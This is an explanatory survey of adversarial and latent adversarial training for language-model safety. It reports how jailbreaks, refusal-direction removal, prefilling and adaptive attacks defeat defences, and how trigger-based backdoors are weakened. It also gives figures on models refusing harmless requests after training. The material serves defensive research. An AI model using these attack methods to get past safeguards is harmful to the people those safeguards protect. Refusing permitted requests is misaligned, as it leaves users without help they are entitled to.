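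Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates more prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position. They give it a harmful answer and let it write requests that could have led there. From 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviors, they keep the 16 that work best against the undefended model, then apply CAT's embedding attacks to them. These are the success rates and usefulness scores for Llama-3-8B:

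| Training | GCG | PAIR | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | Knowledge test (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% | 63.7% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| Generated prompts, no embedding attack | 20% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% | 64.4% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% | 63.9% |

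The "any of five attacks" rate is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeds. On Qwen2.5-14B, it was 93% for CAT, 75% for MixAT and 18% for DAT. DAT also answered fewer of the XSTest requests (46.4%) than CAT (54.4%) or the original model (74.8%).

Almost all of DAT's advantage over CAT comes from attacks that use generated prompts, and the test prompts were generated with the same technique as the training prompts. The harmful behaviors came from different benchmarks, so DAT didn't just memorize requests, but it had been trained on this kind of attack. DAT did slightly worse than CAT against GCG and slightly better against PAIR. The main comparison doesn't include past-tense or translated requests, which would have tested the argument more directly.

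Other experiments do support the idea that coverage matters. The success rate of this attack fell from 54% to 22% as the number of generated prompts per behavior rose from 1 to 16. The success rate was 61% when Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective candidates instead of the 16 most effective, so the prompts' effectiveness mattered as well as their number.

They also prove that training on generated prompts approximates training on all natural prompts if the generator closely matches the distribution of natural prompts. That condition is hard to check, and keeping only the most effective 16 in 1,000 generated prompts changes the distribution.

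### Attackers that adapt after training

Most of these tests ran published attacks without redesigning them for the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and gave the attacks a lot of computation. They used gradients, automated search, attackers trained by reinforcement learning, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The original papers for most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

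Nasr and colleagues group three of the 12 as defences trained on existing attacks:

| Defence | Protects against | Adaptive attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | Automated search | 96% |

The rates aren't comparable across defences, because each was tested differently. For StruQ, the attacker only had to make the model produce a specific phrase. MetaSecAlign was tested on an agent that uses tools, where a fixed set of attacks had succeeded only 2% of the time. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automatic judge don't explain the high rates.

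They draw a parallel with image networks, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed. They write that adversarial training has given meaningful robustness only when the attacks were optimized inside the training loop, and only against the kinds of attack used there. Their evidence for the benefit of optimizing attacks inside the loop comes from images, since they tested neither R2D2 nor CAT. R2D2's results fit both parts of the claim, with attack success rates of 5.5% for GCG and up to 98% for past-tense questions.

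Training against an attacker isn't enough by itself, though. Another of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, uses a detector that its designers trained with a min-max objective to catch adaptive prompt injections, but a learned attacker bypassed it in every case.

Low success rates under automated attacks are also weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. Nasr and colleagues still consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and none of their automated methods is as dependable as PGD is for images. In a subset of their tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

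## Latent adversarial training of language models

Latent adversarial training (LAT) moves the attack from the embeddings to the activations, the numbers that the model's later layers compute from the embeddings. The main purpose of LAT is to protect a model against failures that nobody has found yet.

### Why attack the activations?

Ordinary adversarial training needs inputs that make the model fail, and some of these are hard to find. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) worried that a model might behave well only because it recognizes that it is being trained. To expose such a model, the attacker would have to write a prompt that convincingly imitates real use. It may be easier to put the model into an internal state that leads to bad behaviour, and then train it to behave well in that state.

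*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason. The number of possible inputs is vast, but a model gradually compresses its input into a smaller set of abstract concepts, so many different inputs can lead to similar activations. Suppose the first part of a network computes h = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and passes only h to the later layers. The inputs (1, 2), (0, 3) and (5, −2) all give h = 3, so a defender that learns the right response at h = 3 gives it for all three, even if it trained on only one.

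Casper and colleagues split the network into the layers before the attack, f, and the layers after it, g. The objective is the usual min-max one, with the perturbation added to f(x) instead of x:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This attack is untargeted because the attacker only tries to raise the loss on the correct answer. Casper and colleagues don't expect real attackers to have access to the activations. They use latent attacks in training so that the model withstands unforeseen inputs.

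To test this, they planted trojans, or backdoors, in three models. They then trained the models further on clean data while attacking the inputs or embeddings, attacking the activations, or changing the activations at random.

On ImageNet, LAT gave the best trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness, both to the trojans and to 18 kinds of attack that the network hadn't trained on. The results for language were weaker. In a text classifier, LAT beat training on embedding attacks by only about 1%. In Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed trojans better than training on embedding attacks did with one dataset, but worse with another. In some runs, all three kinds of training made the trojans stronger.

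One possible reason is that the language model's trojans produced nonsense strings. An untargeted attack only has to raise the loss, and many perturbations do that without producing one of these strings. Casper and colleagues also found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training and sensitive to the choice of layer. They did not test it against jailbreaks.

### The targeted training loop

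*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) gave the attacker a specific goal. In its jailbreak experiments, each training example has a harmful request x, a harmful answer r and a refusal c. Language models wrote all three.

At layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, the attacker perturbs the residual stream, a vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The perturbation's ℓ2 norm in each layer may be at most ε, which the researchers chose by trying several values. They found that attacking four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than attacking one. The attacker may change the activations only at the prompt's positions, not the answer's.

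The attacker takes several PGD steps to minimize

L_attack = −log P(r | x, δ) − log(1 − P(c | x, δ))

These are R2D2's toward and away losses with the harmful answer and the refusal swapped. The trainer then applies the usual versions to the defender, under the same perturbation:

L_defence = −log P(c | x, δ) − log(1 − P(r | x, δ))

Suppose the model initially refuses with probability 0.8 and gives the harmful answer with probability 0.1. The attacker's loss is 3.91. If a perturbation changes these probabilities to 0.2 and 0.7, the attacker's loss falls to 0.58 and the defender's rises from 0.33 to 2.81. The trainer's update then makes the refusal more likely under that perturbation.

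A third loss protects the model's usefulness. The trainer computes it on ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset, without any perturbation. For Llama-2, the defender learned to reproduce the answers in the dataset. For Llama-3, the loss instead penalized any difference between the defender's predictions and those of the original model, which generally preserved the model's abilities better.

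### Results on jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues combined latent attacks with embedding attacks and compared the result with plain refusal training, which uses the same losses without perturbations. These are their results for Llama-3-8B. The first five rows give attack success rates:

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
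| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (searches for tokens) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many example dialogues, combined with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The table doesn't separate the effect of the latent attacks from that of the embedding attacks, but the Llama-2 experiments included a model trained with embedding attacks alone. That model was already quite robust, with attack success rates of 3.0% for PAIR and 1.9% for GCG, compared with 17.7% and 16.8% for the original model. Adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness, but with success rates already so low, there was little room for improvement.

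The saving in computation compared with R2D2 is much clearer. Measured in passes through the model, R2D2 needed 6,558 times as much computation as refusal training, while the combined method needed nine times as much. R2D2 also used about 36 times as many GPU-hours as the combined method. The combined method did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure. Embedding attacks alone also took nine times as much computation as refusal training, so by this count the latent attacks added no computation, presumably because one backward pass gives the gradients for every layer.

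The success rates depend heavily on the judge model. With a different judge, GCG's success rate against the original Llama-3 was 59.6% instead of 19.7%, although the methods compared in much the same way. Sheshadri and colleagues also found jailbreaks by hand, including a prompt in which a supposed history student asked where Molotov cocktails came from and how people make them.

### Removing backdoors without the trigger

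Sheshadri and colleagues used five language models from a public competition for their backdoor experiments. Each model answered harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a secret trigger. The researchers tried to remove this behaviour without using the trigger, by applying direct preference optimization (DPO) with and without latent attacks. DPO trains a model to prefer one answer over another.

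The attacker looked for perturbations that made the model prefer the harmful answer. If the trigger works by moving the activations into a state where the model complies, the attacker may find a similar state without knowing the trigger. Scores from the competition's reward model, where higher is safer, suggest that it often did. The first three columns of scores are for prompts with the trigger:

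| Trigger | Before training | DPO | DPO with latent attacks | DPO with latent attacks, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The improvement over DPO alone is large, and accuracy on MMLU fell by less than one percentage point. But the trigger still lowered every score, most of all for ILoveAppleJuice, so the training weakened the backdoors without fully removing them.

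Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger, but they knew roughly what the bad behaviour looked like and had examples of similar text for the attacker to aim at. Their results therefore support a narrower claim than their suggestion that LAT solves the "sleeper agent" problem, in which a model behaves well until a trigger appears and ordinary safety training fails to remove the hidden behaviour. A backdoor with an unexpected effect, such as the nonsense strings in the earlier experiments, would be harder to target.

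### Unlearning

In machine unlearning, developers try to make a model forget certain knowledge. The attacker looks for perturbations that bring the knowledge back, and the defender trains the model to withhold it despite them.

In one experiment, researchers tried to make Llama-2 forget Harry Potter. GPT-4 scored how much the model's answers revealed about the books, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the prompt included a summary of the series, the original model scored 0.58, a model trained to forget without latent attacks 0.12, and one trained with them 0.04. In Spanish, the scores were 0.68, 0.04 and 0.01. Latent attacks lowered accuracy on MMLU from 45.6% to 43.9%.

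In another experiment, researchers tried to remove potentially dangerous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B. The model initially answered 62.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Gradient ascent, an unlearning method, lowered this to 37.4% on its own and to 26.9% when combined with latent attacks.

The researchers then retrained the unlearned models on just two examples of the forgotten text, for up to 20 steps. Accuracy rose to 63.0% in the model unlearned without latent attacks, slightly above the original model, and to 55.4% in the one unlearned with them. Across two unlearning methods and two subjects, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without latent attacks and 59.9% with them. Much of the knowledge of a subject can therefore remain in a model that appears to have lost almost all of it.

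### What perturbations and text can reach

In the small example above, no input can make h negative, but an attacker who may shift h by 2 can move it from 1 to −1. Casper and colleagues reduced this problem by limiting each activation to the range found in the current batch, but this still allows combinations that no input can produce. If one unit computes max(0, x) and another max(0, −x), either can equal 2, but no input makes both equal 2. The targeted attacker has even more freedom because it changes four layers separately, whereas a prompt affects the later layers only through the earlier ones.

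Casper and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage because it lets training cover failures that developers couldn't find with text. But the defender may also waste effort on states that never occur.

The latent attacker is also limited to activations within ε of those a training prompt produces. A person attacking through text can write a completely different prompt, add thousands of words or spread a request over several messages, which may produce activations far outside that limit.

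Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, tested targeted LAT on three models with several kinds of text attack. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100. Each cell gives the average score before and after training:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 49.9 → 6.9 | 29.8 → 4.5 | 63.3 → 9.7 |
| TAP | 34.3 → 17.7 | 21.2 → 7.8 | 65.5 → 19.3 |
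| Requests in other languages | 15.8 → 6.4 | 10.0 → 4.2 | 34.5 → 11.3 |
| Requests hidden in computer code | 23.3 → 19.9 | 22.3 → 19.2 | 25.9 → 22.8 |

LAT therefore helps against several attacks that look nothing like its training prompts, including translated requests, but it helps much less against requests hidden in code.

Chen and colleagues argue that if the attacker always aims for a plain harmful answer, the defender gets little training against role-play, code and other ways of complying. Their attacker has no target answer. It learns a set of perturbation vectors, measures the average shift cₖ that each one causes in a deeper layer, and maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of 2 if they are at right angles, but about 1.4 if they are identical. Maximizing the norm therefore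 favors shifts that are both large and different in direction.

With this method, the score for requests hidden in code fell to between 6 and 9 on all three models. An experiment on Qwen also supports the explanation. Training on the 64 most varied perturbations made the model about as robust as training on all 512, while training on a single targeted perturbation left it more vulnerable. But the targeted attacker here was probably weaker than the original one, because it added only one vector, while the original could perturb each prompt token differently in four layers. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method still explores only the area near the original activations.

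LAT may not even protect a model against larger changes to its activations. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, removed each model's own refusal feature, the direction in its activations that separates harmful from harmless requests. With this feature removed, the original Llama-2-7B-chat refused 20.4% of harmful requests, the version trained with untargeted LAT refused 16.9%, and the version trained on embedding attacks refused 38.1%. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

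### How much does LAT increase over-refusal?

Sheshadri and colleagues found almost no over-refusal, but they tested harmless requests that GPT-4 had written in the style of their harmful ones. Later studies used tests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts of ten types, many of which sound dangerous, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program.

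*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with targeted LAT, applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original model complied with 92.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, but after LAT it complied with 0.4%, or one prompt in 250. It also refused 99.5% of the harmful prompts, so it hardly distinguished between the two. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 24.7% to 9.7%.

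But the model still complied with 82.4% of a different set of harmless prompts, written to look like jailbreaks. Like R2D2, it may have learned to refuse certain kinds of wording.

Other studies also found more over-refusal after LAT, though nothing this extreme. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, ran XSTest on Llama-3-8B, while Chen and colleagues used OR-Bench, another set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones:

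| Study | Model | Test | Answered before LAT | Answered after LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Requests by GPT-4 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | XSTest | 92.4% | 0.4% |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | XSTest | 94.8% | 55.2% |
| Coalson and Hong | Llama-3-8B | XSTest | 98% | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | OR-Bench | 90.0% | 61.6% |
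| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | OR-Bench | 94.4% | 78.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B | OR-Bench | 98.8% | 95.3% |

The 0.4% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what LAT usually does. Liu and colleagues' account of the comparison omits the layers, perturbation limit and harmless training data they used for LAT. They say LAT is sensitive to such details, especially the choice of layers, and report that their own method needed no new settings when they switched from Llama to Qwen. Poor settings could explain much of the collapse on Llama-3.1. But over-refusal also rose clearly in both studies of Llama-3-8B that used difficult prompts.

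Latent attacks may cause some of the defender's refusals of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues note that moving a harmful request's activations towards those of harmless requests can bypass a model's refusals. If the attacker finds such a perturbation, the defender learns to refuse when its activations resemble those of a harmless request. The ordinary conversations in the training data may not correct this, because few of them resemble harmful requests.

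Refusal training can also cause over-refusal without any attacks. In Coalson and Hong's tests, it lowered Llama-2-7B's compliance on XSTest from 72% to 30%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 39.5% of harmless prompts after refusal training and 28.5% after LAT.

The training data can also make a competing method look better. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3.1 complied with 93.6% of the safe XSTest prompts after training with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the internal states behind harmful answers. But *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) points out that the original circuit-breaker models had trained on XSTest. Without those prompts in the training data, compliance fell slightly for the Llama model and drastically for the Mistral model. If Liu and colleagues used the same training data, part of the gap between circuit breakers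 and LAT comes from training on the test prompts.

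## Refusal training with the refusal feature removed

Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) removes the refusal feature from the model's activations, a change known to weaken refusals, and trains the model to refuse anyway. Latent adversarial training instead searches for a damaging change to the activations before every update.

### A direction that affects refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each one, they found a direction in the activations that strongly affects whether the model refuses. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream h at layer l just after each instruction, and took the difference between the two averages:

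r⁽ˡ⁾ = mean of h⁽ˡ⁾(x) over harmful x − mean of h⁽ˡ⁾(x) over harmless x

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two harmless ones give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so their difference is r = (3, 4). Subtracting r from (5, 5) gives (2, 1), the same activation as one of the harmless requests. A model with only these two numbers could no longer distinguish the two requests. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, so other signs of harm can remain.

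Arditi and colleagues calculated r for many layers and token positions and kept the version that affected refusals most. Adding it to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. Removing it made models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse.

The name "refusal feature" describes what the direction does, and Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". *HARC* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B has separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which differ most in its late layers. The paper suggests that some jailbreaks suppress refusal even though the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction fully explains refusal, and Coalson and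 Hong agree that several features are involved. But in the four models they tested, removing one direction still disabled most refusals.

### How jailbreaks change the feature

Arditi and colleagues also found that an adversarial suffix lowered the refusal feature in Qwen 1.8B to about its level on harmless requests, while random suffixes of the same length left it high. They tested only one adversarial suffix on one model.

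Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, extended this to GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human jailbreaks on three models. They measured how the successful attacks of each kind shifted the average activation. All four kinds shifted it away from r, with a cosine well above that for a random direction. When they reran these attacks while holding the feature at its average value for the original requests, most failed.

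This shows that the attacks fail unless the feature is low. It doesn't show that they work only by lowering it, because a high value can make a model refuse even harmless requests. Yu and colleagues report that the intervention hardly changed general ability, but they label those results as removal of the feature, so it isn't clear that they tested this intervention.

Coalson and Hong ran a better-controlled experiment using FlipAttack, which reverses the word order of a request, on a version of Gemma-2-9B with extra refusal training. The attack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded on 82.0% of requests. Restoring that activation lowered the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size lowered it only to 80.0%. The drop to zero therefore depends on the direction of the added vector, not just on disturbing the activations.

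### The ReFAT training loop

ReFAT repeats three steps:

1. Every four updates, the trainer estimates r again in each layer, using 32 harmful and 32 harmless training requests and the last token of the user's message.
2. With probability 0.5, the trainer removes r from the activations of the harmful requests. On Llama-3-8B, this covers layers 8 to 32.
3. The trainer updates the model to refuse the harmful requests and to answer harmless ones, whose activations stay unchanged.

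The loss is

L = −p · E[log f(y | x, H − R)] − (1 − p) · E[log f(y | x, H)] − E[log f(y′ | x′)]

where x is a harmful request, y a refusal, and (x′, y′) a harmless request with its answer. H stands for the activations, R for the values of r in the chosen layers, and p for the probability of removal. If the model refuses with probability 0.9 normally and 0.2 without the feature, the first two terms come to 0.80 and 0.05, so nearly all the pressure comes from the case where the feature is missing. Unlike CAT and targeted LAT, ReFAT has no term that makes a harmful answer less likely, so it needs no examples of harmful answers.

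The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless conversations and 150 safe prompts from XSTest. Yu and colleagues trained for one epoch because longer training raised the average attack success rate.

ReFAT recomputes its attack during training because r changes with the defender. Estimating r takes only a few extra forward passes and no gradient steps. Each update needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. Counting forward and backward passes together, ReFAT needs about one-ninth as many as CAT and LAT and one-thousandth as many as R2D2. Yu and colleagues give a factor of 1,700 for R2D2, which matches the ratio of forward passes alone.

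An attack that takes little compute is useful only if it is strong enough. Yu and colleagues argue that removing the refusal feature approximates the worst perturbation of the activations. They compared r with 99 random vectors of the same length, and the versions of r from the last few layers did more damage than almost all of them. But this test is easy to pass, because in a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3-8B, even the best of 99 random vectors would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with the worst direction. A comparison with the gradient attacks used in LAT would have been much more informative.

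### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested each model on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. In the "feature removed" test, they set the feature to its average value for harmless requests. These are the attack success rates for two of the models, along with the share of safe XSTest prompts that they answered:

| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Human jailbreaks | Feature removed | XSTest answered |
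|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1% | 29.9% | 7.1% | 53.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 7.2% | 50.8% | 96.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | R2D2 | 22.5% | 19.4% | 6.3% | 43.9% | 90.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 8.0% | 36.5% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 6.3% | 45.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 10.4% | 97.6% |
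| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5% | 69.7% | 72.9% | 85.6% | 92.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 88.4% |
| Mistral-7B | R2D2 | 22.7% | 39.5% | 19.2% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 10.1% | 67.2% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B | ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 21.1% | 88.4% |

The most useful comparison is with refusal training that used the same data and loss but never removed the feature. On Llama-3, this refusal training hardly helped against GCG or PAIR, while ReFAT cut both attacks' success rates by at least half. ReFAT had its largest advantage on the test most similar to the attack it was trained against. Results on Gemma-7B were similar. The researchers tuned ReFAT's settings but used the default settings for CAT and R2D2, after finding that small changes often made those methods much worse.

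Other researchers have had less success with ReFAT. Yi, Li and colleagues tested it on four models in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025). On Llama-3-8B, it lowered PAIR's success rate from 62.4% to 23.9%, but the success rate of an attack that combines a prompt template with a random search over tokens fell only from 91.8% to 88.1%. On Mistral-7B, ReFAT did worse than refusal training against four of five attacks. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. The general approach may still work, but the size of ReFAT's advantage is uncertain.

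Some of the GCG attacks that still beat ReFAT led Llama-3 to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the refusal feature from more varied requests. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) may also help explain why these attacks work. It found that models use much the same refusal direction across languages, but that in many languages they separate harmful from harmless requests poorly at the layer where refusal is triggered.

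### Whether refusal can move elsewhere

ReFAT's loss only requires the model to refuse when the estimated refusal feature, r, is missing. The model could learn to recognize harm from several signs, so that an attacker would have to suppress them all. It could also come to rely on a different feature for refusal, one that the estimate misses and an attacker could remove just as easily. In the second case, removing r during training would have little effect, much as FGSM became harmless at the degenerate minimum.

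Estimating r repeatedly makes such an escape harder. If the average activations of harmful and harmless requests start to differ along a new direction, the next estimate will include it. But r doesn't include differences that average out to zero. Suppose a third number in the activation is 2 or −2, equally often, for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones. Its average is zero in both groups, so r has no component along it, even though its square is 4 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one.

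Whether ReFAT models do this is conjecture, but experiments with similar methods show that refusal can move. *Beyond Surface Alignment* proposes DeepRefusal, which removes a single direction during training, calculated beforehand. It also trains the model to refuse after the first words of a harmful answer. With Llama-2-7B, removing the original model's direction from the trained model never produced a harmful answer, but removing the trained model's own direction produced one for 36.9% of requests. Refusal had apparently come to depend partly on a new direction. With Llama-3-8B, the two rates were nearly equal, at 0.4% and 0.2%.

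The researchers also tried estimating the direction repeatedly, as ReFAT does. On Llama-3-8B, an attack that removed the trained model's own direction then succeeded on 75.8% of requests. They found the new estimates unstable and often unable to control refusal. The defender may have adapted in a way that weakened the attack, but noisy estimates would have the same effect. The result also conflicts with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for ReFAT on the same model, though the tests differ.

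When removing the refusal direction fails to break a model, a stronger attack can show whether the model is robust. Coalson and Hong tested two attacks, one that removes the difference-of-means direction and one that removes a direction found by gradient optimization. Both succeeded on more than 90% of requests to the original Gemma-2-2B. After DeepRefusal training, the difference-of-means attack never succeeded, but the gradient-based attack succeeded on 22.0% of requests. As with FGSM, the simpler attack had become a poor test of a model trained against it. But training with the refusal direction removed can't be the only cause of this gap, because CAT, which never removes a refusal direction, produced a similar one on Llama-3-8B (0.0% and 13.5%).

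Coalson and Hong's method addresses the problem by continuing to remove earlier directions. In each of ten rounds, it finds a direction that controls refusal and trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed. When they removed all ten from the trained Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate rose only from 0% to 1%. When training removed only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%, because the model still relied on directions that training no longer removed. ReFAT also removes only its latest estimate, so it might have the same weakness.

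The last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suggest that the model had begun to represent refusal in a nonlinear way, which would resemble the example with 2 and −2, but they haven't tested this. The protection against removal also didn't extend to every attack. When an attacker wrote the start of the answer, the same Llama-3-8B complied with 83.5–87.5% of harmful requests.

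Training against latent attacks doesn't necessarily spread refusal across more directions either. Abbas and colleagues found that after untargeted LAT in Llama-2-7B, the two most important directions accounted for 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after training on embedding attacks. They had expected LAT to spread refusal more widely. The LAT model's refusal direction was also the most effective one to remove from all three versions of the model. These results come from one base model, and a direction that explains more variation doesn't necessarily have more influence on refusal. They also don't show what happens under ReFAT, which attacks the refusal feature directly.

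The wording of the refusals may matter too. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026), a study of OLMo-2 1B, linked repetitive openings to refusal features concentrated in a few dimensions. More varied openings could make refusals harder to remove.

### Over-refusal, masking and calibration

A model that learns to refuse without the refusal feature may also start refusing harmless requests. *Beyond Surface Alignment* tested this by varying p, the probability of removal in DeepRefusal. The method draws once for each layer and again for each token, so at p = 0.5 it removes the direction in about a quarter of the possible places. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

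| p | Attack success with the direction removed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Raising p above 0.5 brought almost no further protection but many more unnecessary refusals.

In Yu and colleagues' tests, ReFAT barely changed the share of XSTest prompts that models answered, but the training data included other prompts from XSTest. On OR-Bench, Yi and colleagues found that ReFAT raised Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 10.0% to 29.2%. They also found that before adversarial training, the model's activations for harmless prompts that sound dangerous lay close to those for ordinary harmless prompts. Afterwards, they lay between the harmless and harmful groups, which would explain why the model refused more of these prompts.

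Their own method, LATPC, tries to remove only the parts of the feature that matter most. It compares pairs of harmful and harmless requests and keeps the dimensions where the difference varies least. Suppose the difference is 2, 2 and 2 in one dimension and −4, 1 and 9 in another. Both average 2, so ReFAT would subtract 2 from each, while LATPC might change only the first. The altered activations are

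H − λ · M ⊙ D

where D is the average difference, λ sets the strength of the attack, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. M is the mask, with 1 for each dimension that LATPC keeps and 0 for the rest.

Low variance is a weak sign of importance, because a dimension that is always zero has the lowest possible variance. The mask also makes less difference than it might seem to, since robustness was best when it kept about 80% of the dimensions.

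LATPC's second part, calibration, works after training. A linear classifier in each layer checks whether a request looks like a harmless prompt that merely sounds dangerous. If so, LATPC moves its activations just far enough towards those of ordinary harmless requests for the classifier to change its answer. The attack in this table is again the template with a random token search:

| Model | Measure | ReFAT | LATPC without calibration | LATPC with calibration |
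|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Attack success | 88.1% | 67.9% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmless prompts refused | 29.2% | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Attack success | 96.9% | 10.7% | 26.4% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmless prompts refused | 45.7% | 83.1% | 45.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Attack success | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-7B | Harmless prompts refused | 23.8% | 48.5% | 33.1% |

Yi and colleagues conclude that LATPC balances safety and usefulness better than earlier methods. The advantage is clearest for Mistral, where LATPC refused about as many harmless prompts as ReFAT but resisted the attack far better. For Llama-3, the paper gives two over-refusal rates for the full method, 36.2% and 26.2%, so it isn't clear whether LATPC refused more or fewer harmless prompts than ReFAT.

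Without calibration, LATPC refused far more harmless prompts than ReFAT on all three models, so the mask didn't prevent over-refusal. Calibration reduced over-refusal, but it made attacks easier on Mistral, as one would expect from moving activations towards those of harmless requests. It's harder to explain why calibration made the attack much less successful on Llama-3, where it accounted for most of LATPC's advantage over ReFAT.

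## Language models trained as attacker and defender together

ReFAT's attacker follows a single rule, so the defender only has to withstand the attacks that rule produces. A learned attacker can change its approach when the old one stops working. In Self-RedTeam, which Liu and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, one language model learns both roles by playing against itself, a method called self-play.

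### One model in two roles

Each game starts from a seed, a plain request from the WildJailbreak dataset. Half of the seeds are harmful, such as a request for a program that deletes government files. The other half resemble harmful requests but are harmless, such as a request for a program that reads public government files.

1. The model, acting as the attacker, rewrites the seed. It disguises a harmful request or makes a harmless one look suspicious, and it should keep the original intent.
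2. The same model, acting as the defender, answers the rewritten prompt.
3. A judge model, WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal.
4. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded outputs more likely in each role.

Both players reason in writing before they produce their output, and neither sees the other's reasoning. The attacker rewrites only half of the seeds, and the defender gets the rest unchanged so that it also practises on plain requests.

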